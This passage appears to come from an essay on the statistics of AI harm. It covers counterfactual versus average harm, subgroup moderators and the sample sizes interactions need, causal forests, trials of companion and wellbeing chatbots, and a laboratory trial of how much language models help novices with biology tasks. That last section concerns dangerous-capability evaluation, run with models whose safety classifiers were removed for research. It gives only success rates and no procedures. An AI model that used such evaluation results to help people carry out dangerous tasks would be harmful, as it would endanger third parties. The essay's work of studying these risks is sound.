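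When two options differ in their average outcomes, giving extra weight to harm can favour the one with the worse average. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, object that more people will generally die if policymakers count the deaths they cause more heavily than the deaths they fail to prevent.

Gelman and Mikhaeil illustrate the problem with Russian roulette. A player can switch from a six-chamber gun to a seven-chamber gun. Each gun holds one bullet, so switching cuts the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, then out of every 42 players, on average 6 would die only with the six-chamber gun, 5 only with the seven-chamber gun and 1 with both. Someone who counts a death caused by switching as twice as bad as a death prevented would calculate a net benefit of 6 − 2 × 5 = −4 and reject the switch, even though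 it reduces the total number of deaths.

Gelman and Mikhaeil think the mistake is to treat chance as a fixed feature of the player. No player is bound to die with a seven-chamber gun, because another spin of the cylinder might give a different result. They recommend first working out each person's chance of survival with each option, and only then giving extra weight to losses. Switching improves every player's chance of survival, so there are no losses to count.

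They contrast this with two antidotes to a deadly snakebite. One fails in people with a certain genetic condition, who make up a sixth of the population, and the other fails in people with an unrelated condition, who make up a seventh. The numbers are the same as before, but switching antidotes would now kill particular people whom the old one would have saved. Giving extra weight to harm makes more sense here.

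A chatbot could cause either kind of harm. It resembles the gun if it occasionally gives a dangerous answer by chance, whoever is asking, and the antidote if it reliably makes delusions worse in people prone to them. A trial that records one outcome per person can't distinguish between these cases.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the preference for the deadlier gun looks sensible in other settings. In their example, a sixth of arrestees would be rearrested if a judge released them without bail, and a seventh if the judge imposed cash bail. A judge might still release them without bail, out of reluctance to let the state do harm. But much of the example's appeal comes from the burden bail places on everyone who has to pay it. A judge could give that burden a fixed weight and reach the same decision from the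 two rearrest rates, without considering what would have happened to any arrestee under the other decision.

### Effects that nobody can observe

Sarvet and Stensrud also object to basing policy on facts that nobody can check. Patients hardly ever learn whether they would have survived on the other treatment, so nobody can tell afterwards how well the policy met its own standard.

Sarvet and Stensrud describe an alternative called interventionist harm, under which a treatment harms a patient if people with the same known, relevant characteristics do worse on it on average. They suggest that this is closer to medical ethics in practice, where a doctor who follows the "due standard of care" has done nothing wrong even if the patient would have done better on an equally good alternative. By this definition, neither A nor B is harmful unless the company knows something about who loses.

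The two definitions agree on when the data show harm. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, prove that the lower bound on the share of people harmed is above zero exactly when the same data show that some group does worse on average. They reanalyse an imaginary drug that Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl had used to defend the counterfactual approach. In a trial, the drug lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points. Combining the trial data with records of men who chose whether to take the drug shows that 21% of men would die with it and live without it.

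Sarvet and Stensrud find the same harm by comparing averages. Among men who would avoid the drug if left to choose, it raises the death rate by 70 percentage points. The figures imply that these men are 30% of the total, so the extra deaths among them amount to 21% of all the men.

Their proof covers how to detect harm but not how to weigh it against gains. If the company has no information about who loses from B, neither approach will detect any harm, but 50,000 people will still be worse off. The objection to unobservable facts is also weaker if counterfactuals don't require each person's response to be fixed in advance. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) defines them without that assumption, though researchers still couldn't observe the share of people harmed.

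### Three antibiotic choices that go in a circle

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue that minimising the number of people harmed can lead to contradictory choices. Their example uses hypothetical patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet made them ill. The table shows the share of patients who would have each outcome.

| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
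|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | – | – |
| 2. Infection resistant to strong antibiotics | – | 1/2 | – |
| 3. Infection resistant to weak antibiotics | – | – | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | – | – |
| 5. Cure with side effects | – | 1/2 | – |
| 6. Cure without side effects | – | – | 1/6 |

Suppose doctors adopt a new treatment whenever it helps at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics leave a patient worse off than no treatment only if the patient develops resistance to them, which half of patients do. At least half therefore benefit, so the doctors adopt them.

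Weak antibiotics are worse than strong ones only for the patients whom strong ones would have cured, who are again half of the total. The doctors switch to weak antibiotics. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients now do worse than they would have without treatment, so by the same rule the doctors should stop treating patients.

The circle arises because the rule ignores the size of each gain or loss, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. Ranking the treatments by average score can't produce a circle, because each treatment has a single average. With the outcomes scored from 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5. But Sawant and Stensrud show that changing the scores, while keeping the outcomes in the same order, can produce any ranking of the treatments. Averages give a consistent answer only once somebody has decided how much worse death is than a resistant infection.

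The example doesn't refute Richens and colleagues' formula, which measures the size of a loss and compares every treatment with the same default. Each treatment then has one score, so the ranking can't form a circle. But the ranking depends heavily on which treatment is the default. With the scores from 1 to 6, the averages are equal, so any aversion to harm ranks the default first, whichever treatment it is.

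Koch and colleagues offer the best reply in defence of counterfactual comparisons in general. They argue that the circle comes from splitting one decision into three. Someone choosing among three treatments can evaluate them all together, giving each a score that depends on how the same patient would do with the other two. They prove that averages of such scores satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, which requires someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z.

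For instance, one could score each treatment by how many of the other two it beats for the same patient. If a patient's three outcomes are unrelated, the average scores are 1.11 for no treatment, 1.00 for strong antibiotics and 0.89 for weak antibiotics. This scoring removes the circle, but it ranks strong antibiotics above weak ones, although weak ones win when doctors compare only those two. Koch and colleagues accept that the ranking of two options can depend on a third. Their proof shows that counterfactual comparisons are not incoherent, but a drug regulator might still find that dependence hard to defend.

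### The worst-off and the worst affected

People who worry about safety often look at the bottom of the distribution instead of the average. They can do this in two ways, which may rank systems differently. One is to compare the average outcome of the worst-off fifth in each group, which a trial identifies. The other is to average the individual effects among the fifth of people whom the system harmed most, which a trial doesn't identify.

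The table shows test scores for five equal sets of users, ordered by how well they would do with the control.

| Users | Control | System P | Effect of P | System Q | Effect of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 10 | 30 | +20 | 12 | +2 |
| Second fifth | 30 | 40 | +10 | 32 | +2 |
| Middle fifth | 50 | 50 | 0 | 52 | +2 |
| Fourth fifth | 70 | 70 | 0 | 72 | +2 |
| Strongest fifth | 90 | 70 | −20 | 92 | +2 |
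| Average | 50 | 52 | +2 | 52 | +2 |

P and Q both raise the average score by two points. The worst-off fifth score 30 with P and only 12 with Q, so P is better if the aim is to raise the lowest scores. But the worst-affected fifth lose 20 points with P and gain 2 with Q, which makes Q better if the aim is to avoid making anyone worse off.

The scores in each group only narrow the average effect on the worst-affected fifth to between −60 and −20 with P, and between −78 and +2 with Q. Because these ranges overlap, a trial couldn't show which system harmed its worst-affected fifth more.

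In an example from Kallus, outcomes in both groups follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The average effect on the worst-affected tenth of people is 0 if the outcomes each person would have in the two groups are perfectly correlated, about −2.5 if they are unrelated and −3.5 if they are exactly reversed. An analyst can limit how favourable this average could be by using characteristics recorded before assignment to estimate the average effect for each kind of person. The true average effect on the worst-affected tenth is at least as bad as the average for the tenth of people with the lowest estimates.

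Kallus's *What's the Harm?* shows that when outcomes are only good or bad, the share harmed and the average effect completely determine this measure. With update B, the worst-affected tenth consists of the 5% who are harmed and another 5% who are unaffected, so their average effect is −0.5.

### What each idea of safety requires

Whether safety depends on individual effects therefore depends on what a company means by "safe".

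| A system is safe if... | Information needed | What a two-group trial provides |
|---|---|---|
| People do well on average | Average outcome in each group | The answer |
| Few people end up in a terrible state | Rate of that outcome in each group | The answer |
| The worst-off do as well as possible | Average outcome of the worst-off in each group | The answer |
| No known group loses on average | Average effect in each group | The answer, if researchers recorded the groups |
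| It makes few people worse off | Share harmed | Bounds |
| Nobody suffers a large setback | Individual effects on the worst affected | Bounds |

A company that gives extra weight to harm can sometimes decide without knowing the share harmed. When good outcomes are common, the worst case is that the new system caused every bad outcome in its group. Putting h = 1 − p₁ into the formula for the value of an update shows that the update is still worthwhile if:

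w ≤ (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)

The right-hand side is the rate of bad outcomes with the control divided by the rate with the new system. An update that halves the rate of bad outcomes is therefore acceptable even to someone who counts harm double. For interval cancers in the MASAI trial, the ratio is 1.76 / 1.55, or about 1.14, so AI-supported screening passes this test only if the weight on harm is no higher than that. The worst case is far-fetched in this example, though. Sarvet and Stensrud caution that planning for the worst case is only one way to handle the uncertainty, and that other ways can lead to different decisions even with unlimited data.

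Updates A and B both have a ratio of exactly 1. Although A harms nobody, a trial alone can't justify either update to someone who weighs harm even slightly more than an equal gain.

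## Finding out who responds differently

A company that knew which users were worse off with update B could leave them on the current version and give the update to everybody else. A randomised comparison can't identify these users individually, but it can show whether a recognisable kind of user is worse off on average. To do that, researchers need a moderator, a characteristic recorded before assignment that predicts how large the update's effect on a person will be.

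Suppose the characteristic is whether a user is a beginner. The average effect among beginners is:

(mean of Y(1) among beginners) − (mean of Y(0) among beginners)

Chance decides which beginners get the new system, so a trial estimates this difference in the same way as the overall one. Knowing who is a beginner also explains some of the variation in individual effects, which splits into two parts:

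Var(effect) = variance between the subgroups' average effects + average variance within subgroups

A large enough trial identifies the first part for any characteristic that researchers record. It can only put bounds on the second part.

### Cronbach's payoff curves

In his 1957 address, Cronbach drew the outcome of each treatment as a line that rises or falls with a person's aptitude. If two lines are parallel, aptitude predicts how well people do, but everybody should get the treatment with the higher line. If the lines cross, the best treatment depends on the person's aptitude. With three treatments, the one with the best average can be the wrong choice for most people, as in this imaginary comparison of AI tutors for three equal-sized groups of pupils.

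| Pupils | Tutor A | Tutor B | Tutor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Intermediate | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| Advanced | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 70 |

A school that compared the tutors by average score would buy C for everyone, but C is the best tutor only for the intermediate pupils. Giving B to the beginners and A to the advanced pupils instead would raise the average from 70 to 80.

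Cronbach gave a real example from Vienna, where Wolfgang Böhm showed children a film about a small boy and his toy elephant at the zoo, while matched groups read the words of the soundtrack. Average comprehension was nearly the same, so comparing the averages would have shown no clear advantage for either film or text. But scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with learning from the film and only 0.30 with learning from the text. If comprehension was equally spread out in both groups, children one standard deviation above average on the mental test learned about 0.47 standard deviations more from the film than from the text, and those one standard deviation below average learned about 0.47 less.

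A characteristic can also predict outcomes very well without being a moderator. People with a history of psychosis are more likely than others to have a crisis whichever chatbot they use. That history moderates an update's effect only if the update changes their risk by a different amount than it changes other people's.

*Precise Answers to Vague Questions* warns that whether two groups respond by different amounts depends on the scale. Suppose an update doubles everyone's risk of a crisis, from 2% to 4% for people with a history of psychosis and from 0.05% to 0.1% for others. The ratio is the same for both groups, but the update causes 200 extra crises per 10,000 people in the first group and 5 in the second. The number of extra crises is usually the better measure for judging safety, because it shows where the harm will occur.

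### Why Cronbach changed his mind

Cronbach spent much of the next two decades looking for cases in education where the better teaching method depended on the pupil. In 1975 he published a gloomier paper, *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, in which he compared the search to entering a hall of mirrors. Interactions between pupils and teaching methods that appeared in one study often failed to appear in the next. Those that held up tended to depend on something else, such as the subject or the teacher, whose effect might in turn depend on another characteristic of the pupil.

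Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 kinds of people, so a trial with 1,000 participants has, on average, less than one person of each kind. Researchers have to assume that most combinations don't matter, and they can check only a few of those assumptions.

Cronbach also complained that "generalizations decay", because people and institutions change. Findings about AI probably decay faster than findings about schools. A chatbot may mislead beginners in a trial, but the next model may not, and beginners may have become more suspicious by then. This is a good reason not to treat a moderator as a permanent fact about users, but it is a weaker reason not to look for moderators in A/B tests, because a company can repeat the analysis with every update.

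### The price of an interaction

Statisticians call the difference between two subgroups' average effects an interaction, and the average effect on everybody the main effect. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, works out how many more people a trial needs to detect the interaction. Suppose N people are divided equally between two treatments, and outcomes have a standard deviation of σ within each group. The standard error of the main effect is:

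√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

If half of the people are beginners, the interaction compares four averages with N/4 people in each:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many people. Gelman thinks it is more reasonable in most research to expect an interaction half as large as the main effect. For example, a treatment might raise scores by 25 points in one half of the population and 15 in the other, for a main effect of 20 and an interaction of 10. Detecting that interaction takes 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect.

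Uneven subgroups require larger samples. By the same algebra, if the subgroup is a share q of the participants, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes 1/(q(1 − q)) times as many people as detecting the main effect. The table applies this to a main effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which takes 785 people to detect with 80% power.

| Subgroup's share | Interaction as large as the main effect | Interaction half as large |
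|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times (3,100 people) | 16 times (12,600 people) |
| 10% | 11 times (8,700 people) | 44 times (34,900 people) |
| 1% | 101 times (79,000 people) | 404 times (317,000 people) |

Researchers who can recruit selectively can reduce this figure. If beginners are 10% of the population, enrolling equal numbers of beginners and other users reduces it from 11 to 4.

A trial with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large, assuming the sample splits evenly between subgroups. Gelman points out that even a significant result from such a trial is misleading, because significant estimates are, on average, more than three times the true interaction.

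The figures are less discouraging for safety than for most research, because a subgroup that does worse while the average outcome improves must respond very differently from everyone else. If half of users do worse and the overall effect is still positive, the difference in effect between the two halves (the interaction) is more than twice the overall effect. A trial large enough to detect the overall effect will therefore usually detect the interaction too.

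Large losses can be easy to detect even in a small subgroup. In the earlier example, an update raised the rate of good outcomes from 90% to 92% overall but lowered it from 80% to 60% among beginners, who were a tenth of all users. Detecting the overall gain would take about 3,200 users in each group. Detecting the fall among beginners would take about 79 beginners in each group, or about 790 users in each group overall. A test large enough to detect the overall gain would therefore include about four times as many users as it needed to detect the harm to beginners, provided that someone had recorded who was a beginner.

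Many published interactions rest on a simpler mistake. Researchers often conclude that two subgroups differ because the effect is significant in one and not in the other, as the statistics blog Data Colada explains. Suppose an AI tutor raises beginners' scores by 6 points and advanced pupils' scores by 3, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the first gain is significant, but the difference between them is 3 points with a standard error of 3.5, which could easily be due to chance.

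### Aspirin and star signs

In 1988 the ISIS-2 trial showed that aspirin saves lives after a suspected heart attack. The investigators randomly assigned 17,187 patients to aspirin or placebo and counted deaths from vascular causes over five weeks. They also divided the patients by star sign to show how misleading subgroup results can be.

| Star sign | Died on aspirin | Died on placebo | Difference |
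|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 11.1% | 10.2% | +0.9 points |
| The other ten signs | 9.0% | 12.1% | −3.1 points |
| All patients | 9.4% | 11.8% | −2.4 points |

Aspirin appeared to do slight harm to people born under Gemini or Libra and to benefit everyone else greatly. This difference is spurious, but it remains when the two effects are compared directly, as Data Colada recommends. The effects differ by 4 percentage points, or about 3.1 standard errors, so a researcher who had predicted in advance that Gemini and Libra would do badly could have reported a p-value of about 0.002.

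But nobody predicted the result for Gemini and Libra. The investigators could see the results before choosing that pair from the 66 possible pairs of signs. Even if aspirin helps everyone equally, the two signs with the worst results will differ from the other ten by about 2.1 standard errors on average, which is past the usual threshold for significance. In that case, the chance that some pair would look as bad as Gemini and Libra did is up to about 6%.

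Smaller trials produce false subgroups even more readily. Suppose a treatment helps everyone by the same amount, and a trial has 80% power to detect that benefit. If researchers divide the participants into ten equal subgroups, the chance that the treatment appears harmful in at least one is about seven in eight.

These mistakes kill patients when doctors act on them. A doctor who believed the star-sign result would withhold aspirin from a sixth of patients. Researchers usually guard against such mistakes by naming a few moderators before the trial, with a reason for each, and by using a stricter threshold when they test several. This works well for suspicions people already have, but it can't uncover a vulnerable group that nobody thought of.

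### Searching in one half, estimating in the other

Causal forests are a way to search for unexpected moderators without treating every chance pattern as real. The economists Susan Athey and Guido Imbens published the main idea in 2016, and Athey and the statistician Stefan Wager extended it two years later.

A causal forest consists of many decision trees. To grow each tree, the algorithm takes a random part of the sample and divides it in half. Using the first half, it finds a yes-or-no question, such as whether a user is under 25, that splits people into two sets whose average effects differ as much as possible. It splits each set again in the same way, and stops when the sets would become too small. Then it sorts the people in the second half by the same questions and uses only their outcomes to estimate the effect in each final set. Athey and Imbens call this estimation "honest" because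 the data used to choose the subgroups are not used to measure their effects.

A single tree is unstable, since a slightly different sample may lead to quite different questions, so the algorithm grows thousands. To estimate the effect for a particular kind of person, it weights each participant by how often the trees put that participant in the same final set as such a person. It then compares the weighted average outcomes of the treatment and control groups.

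The ISIS-2 trial illustrates the benefit of honest estimation. Suppose aspirin cuts everyone's risk of death by 2.4 percentage points. If an analyst uses half of the patients to pick the two star signs for which aspirin looks worst, aspirin will seem, on average, to raise the risk for people with those signs by about 0.8 points. In the other half, the estimate for people with the same two signs will average the true 2.4-point reduction.

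Researchers can test a whole forest in a similar way. They set some participants aside, rank them by the effect the forest predicts, and compare the treatment and control groups at the top and bottom of the ranking. If the treatment effect is no worse for the people predicted to lose from the treatment than for the others, the forest's predictions are not useful.

Honest estimation makes false discoveries less convincing, but it uses up data and doesn't reduce the number of people needed to detect a real interaction. The lost data would matter in a trial of 200 people, but much less in an A/B test of 200,000. A forest also can't use characteristics that nobody recorded. Companies usually know a lot about how people have used their products and much less about their mental health, and they might prefer it that way for good privacy reasons.

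### Why heavy use isn't a moderator

The best-known claim about who suffers from chatbots comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and collected more than 300,000 messages from 981 people. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

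Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of the assigned condition. But people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. These associations were small.

The first result is only moderately reassuring. Each of the three modes had about 327 participants, so without adjusting for people's starting scores, the trial had 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two modes. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

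The heavy users may have been lonelier to begin with. Suppose half of the participants are prone to loneliness and average 60 on a loneliness scale, while the rest average 40. If 70% of the lonelier half and 30% of the others become heavy users, then heavy users will average 54 and light users 46, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. If heavy use reduced loneliness by 3 points, heavy users would still be 5 points lonelier than light users.

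Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial helps but can't remove the problem, because someone who loses a job in the second week may become lonelier and also have more time to chat.

Researchers also cannot treat how much people choose to use a system as a moderator. A moderator is a characteristic people have before assignment, so those who share it are the same kinds of people in every group. Use during the trial comes after assignment, and the assigned system may affect it. For example, an engaging voice could make heavy users of people who would have sent only a few text messages. Heavy users of voice and heavy users of text would then be different kinds of people, and comparing them would lose the advantage of random assignment. The problem is worse when the control group has no chatbot, because nobody can tell which of its members would have become heavy users.

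None of this shows that heavy use is harmless. Researchers could find out more by randomly giving some willing users a daily limit. They could also use information from before the trial to predict who will become a heavy user, then compare the trial groups among the predicted heavy users.

A proper moderator is easier to find in A/B tests of a new version, because most users were already using the old one and their past use can serve as the moderator. For instance, before releasing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI could have compared its effects on people who already spent hours a day with ChatGPT with its effects on everyone else. A short survey before assignment could also record the type of relationship people have with a chatbot. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who use AI socially into five types, from those who treat it as a useful object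 to those with an intimate bond. Their survey doesn't show whether the types respond differently to a change in the product, but an experiment could.

Studies that simply follow users can last longer than most trials, but they have the same weakness as the comparison of heavy and light users. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an AI character chat service, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who kept up more intense use had lower wellbeing at the end, even allowing for their wellbeing at the start, and the paper links this mainly to spending less time with other people in person. But the second survey measured use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't show whether the chatbot displaced friends or people who had lost friends turned to the chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the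 original participants didn't answer the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

### Two trials that looked for differences

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested proper moderators. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to get access to Flourish, a wellbeing app built around a chatbot called Sunnie, or to join a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings (by 0.33 standard deviations), and their loneliness had fallen faster. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. They analysed all students by assigned group, however little the students used the app, which avoids the problem with heavy users.

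They then checked whether the effects varied with demographic characteristics or with mental health at the start, and found no significant moderation after correcting for multiple comparisons. But the trial was too small to show that the app suits everybody equally. About 350 students contributed to the comparison of positive feelings in the final week. If a characteristic divided them into two equal groups, an interaction would have needed to be about 0.6 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detection, even before the correction. The app could therefore have done almost nothing for one half of the students and nearly twice the average for the other half. For a subgroup of 10%, the interaction would have needed to be about one standard deviation.

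The evidence for the app's benefits also warrants some caution. Students on a waiting list know that they are missing something, and those with the app may have felt better partly because they expected to. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) used a more demanding control. Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games, and analysed the 155 who finished. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. It seemed to increase people's desire for company and support in the first two weeks, but the difference had gone by the end.

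Guingrich and Graziano also asked whether vulnerable people were more affected. They sorted the 78 people in the chatbot group into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable users, based on five measures from the first day, including loneliness and current mental health conditions. The two sets reported similar effects on their social lives.

That result can't settle whether the chatbot is safe for vulnerable people. The researchers compared vulnerable participants with the others within the chatbot group, and separately within the games group. A test for moderation would compare the chatbot's effect, relative to word games, between vulnerable and other participants. With 31 and 47 people, a difference had to be about 0.65 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected.

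The outcome was also a poor measure of harm. Participants rated how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been on a seven-point scale, and the researchers scored each answer by its distance from the neutral midpoint. A user who rated the chatbot slightly harmful therefore got the same score as one who rated it slightly helpful. If Replika had been good for the less vulnerable and equally bad for the more vulnerable, this comparison would have found no difference.

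The paper gives more prominence to anthropomorphism, the tendency to see the chatbot as humanlike. People who wanted company more on the first day later saw Replika as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported greater effects on their social lives, mostly positive. But the researchers measured anthropomorphism during the trial, so it has the same problem as heavy use. People may also have come to see Replika as more humanlike because it was helping them.

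The desire for company, by contrast, is a legitimate moderator, because the researchers measured it before participants knew which task they would get. It predicted the size of the reported effects with a coefficient of 0.29 in the chatbot group (significant) and 0.19 in the games group (not significant). But the published figures imply that the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.16, so it could easily be chance. Inferring that the groups differ because only one coefficient is significant is the mistake that Data Colada describes. People who wanted company may have reported larger effects from whatever task they were given.

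### The people who weren't in the trials

A trial can't show how a chatbot affects people who never took part. The three trials enrolled 1,650 people in all. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the participants were typical of those users, about one of them would have shown such signs in any given week.

The participants were probably healthier than that. Cachia and colleagues describe their students as a non-clinical sample. Guingrich and Graziano recruited people with good approval ratings on Prolific, a website for paid research, and asked them for daily screenshots. Anyone who managed fewer than four days in a week could be dropped from the study. These are sensible ways to get reliable data, but they favour organised people, and someone in a crisis is likely to drop out. The 31 "vulnerable" users were vulnerable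 compared with the rest of the group, not necessarily at risk of psychosis or suicide.

Researchers could deliberately recruit people at high risk, which would require far fewer participants. If 10% of at-risk people would have a crisis during the trial anyway, detecting a version that doubles the rate takes about 200 people in each group. In the general population, with a rate of 0.07%, it takes about 34,000. The number of extra crises is similar, at about 20 in the first case and 24 in the second, because researchers need to observe roughly that many to distinguish the effect from chance. A trial designed for at-risk people could also have a clinician look after them, whereas in an ordinary A/B test they don't know they are in danger and nobody is looking after them.

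Medicine has a precedent in the International Suicide Prevention Trial, published in 2003. It randomly assigned 980 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder, all at high risk of suicide, to clozapine or olanzapine, two antipsychotics, for two years. The MIT and OpenAI trial had almost exactly as many participants. Both groups of patients saw clinicians equally often. Thirty-four patients on clozapine attempted suicide, compared with 55 on olanzapine.

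A similar trial of chatbots would be easiest to justify if it enrolled only people who already used the chatbot being tested. Researchers could invite users at high risk and randomly give half of them a version with extra safeguards, while the others kept the current one. Participants would need to be well enough to understand what they were agreeing to, and to have a clinician they could reach at any hour. An independent committee would review the results as they came in and stop the trial if one group was clearly doing worse, to limit the number of extra crises.

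Such close supervision makes the results harder to apply to ordinary users, because clinicians in the trial step in at the first sign of trouble and most users have nobody watching them. The suicide trial partly dealt with this by counting hospital admissions to prevent suicide as outcomes, alongside suicide attempts. A chatbot trial could likewise count each time a clinician intervened. This would show which version led more people towards a crisis, but not how many of them would have reached one without the intervention.

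## Misuse trials, where a few successes matter

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system improves people's ability to do a task, often a dangerous one such as making a biological weapon. A trial of a companion chatbot looks for users the system harms, but in an uplift trial the main concern is the users it helps most, because they could harm other people, who may never have used the system.

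What matters to the potential victims is roughly this product:

successful attackers = people who try × share of them who succeed

If a hundred novices all get slightly better at laboratory work but still fail, there are still no successful attackers, whereas there is one if a single novice succeeds and the other 99 learn nothing.

This makes the statistics easier in one respect. Suppose a system, like update B, helps 5% of novices to succeed and misleads a different 5% into failing. The share of people who can do the task stays the same, and which people can do it makes little difference to the victims, so there is no need to know how the system affects each person. But an attacker whom the system misleads can give up on it and go back to a search engine. The danger then depends on the share of people who succeed only with the system, and a trial can only put bounds on that share.

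### Equal averages, unequal dangers

Suppose experts score novices' work on a dangerous task from 0 to 100, and a real attempt would need a score above 80 to succeed. One large group has the internet, and another has both the internet and a language model. Scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same average, but the model group's scores are more spread out.

| | Internet only | Internet and language model |
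|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 15 |
| Score that the top 1% exceed | 73 | 85 |
| People above 80, per 100,000 | 135 | 2,275 |

The average gain is zero, yet about 17 times as many people pass the threshold. This could happen if the model gives both good and bad advice, which helps people who can spot its mistakes and misleads those who can't.

The average can also overstate the risk. If the model mostly helped the weakest novices, it might raise the average score to 55 and cut the standard deviation to 8. Then 89 people per 100,000 would score above 80, fewer than with the internet alone.

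A trial would need about 400 people in each group to detect the difference between 135 and 2,275 people per 100,000 scoring above 80, by the formula used earlier for rare harms. It would need only about 50 per group to detect the difference in spread. But the spread gives the number of people above 80 only if the scores follow a bell curve, and that assumption is hardest to check at the far end of the curve.

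### The laboratory trial

The largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks using non-pathogenic materials, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

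The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, so the trial compared the shares of people who passed a threshold, not average scores. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

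The interval is wide because there were only nine successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The observed rates were much lower, so by their calculation the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

The control group was still very useful. Without it, four novices completing the core tasks with a chatbot's help might have looked like proof that the chatbot was dangerous.

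The trial also measured how many people succeeded more precisely than how much the models helped. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to predict the results. The median forecasts were success rates of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with language models. The 27% forecast was clearly too high, since a 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%. But the forecasts also imply that the models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval for that ratio.

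Taking the observed rates at face value, the bounds on individual effects also allow for anywhere from 0% to 5.2% of novices to succeed only with the models. At 5.2%, nobody would succeed both with the models and with only the internet, so attackers who tried each in turn would succeed 11.8% of the time, compared with 6.6% for those who had only the internet. The true share is probably below 5.2%, because the most able novices would tend to do well either way.

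Few people succeeded, so Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. For the core tasks, the estimate is 1.32. People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, although the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results.

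### What a random effect for skill leaves out

The pooled analysis does include individual differences, but only in skill. In outline, it assumes that:

log-odds of success = ease of the task + effect of language models on that task + participant's skill

The model works with the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The last term is a random effect. The analysis assumes that skill follows a bell curve across participants, and uses each person's results on several tasks to estimate the curve's width. Hong and colleagues tested several versions of the model on results held back from the fitting, and the versions with a skill term predicted those results much better, so some participants were evidently better than others across tasks.

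That doesn't show that language models helped some participants more than others. The equation has no term for how each person responds to using a model, so it adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds on a given task. The gain in percentage points can still differ, because people start with different chances of success. If language models double the odds, someone with a 5% chance rises to 9.5%, and someone with a 50% chance rises to 67%. But that pattern follows from the formula, which can't represent a system that helps able people and misleads the rest, as in the example with equal averages.

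Each person attempted several tasks, so an analyst could estimate the spread of skill separately in the two groups as a rough check. A wider spread among people with language models would suggest that the effect varied from person to person, by the same reasoning as with unequal variances.

Hong and colleagues also looked for moderators and found none. They could test for them on only one core task, cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the others. Estimating interactions requires large samples, so their estimates are very imprecise.

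| Characteristic | Change in the models' effect per standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Biology experience | × 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 |
| Experience with language models | × 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | × 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 |

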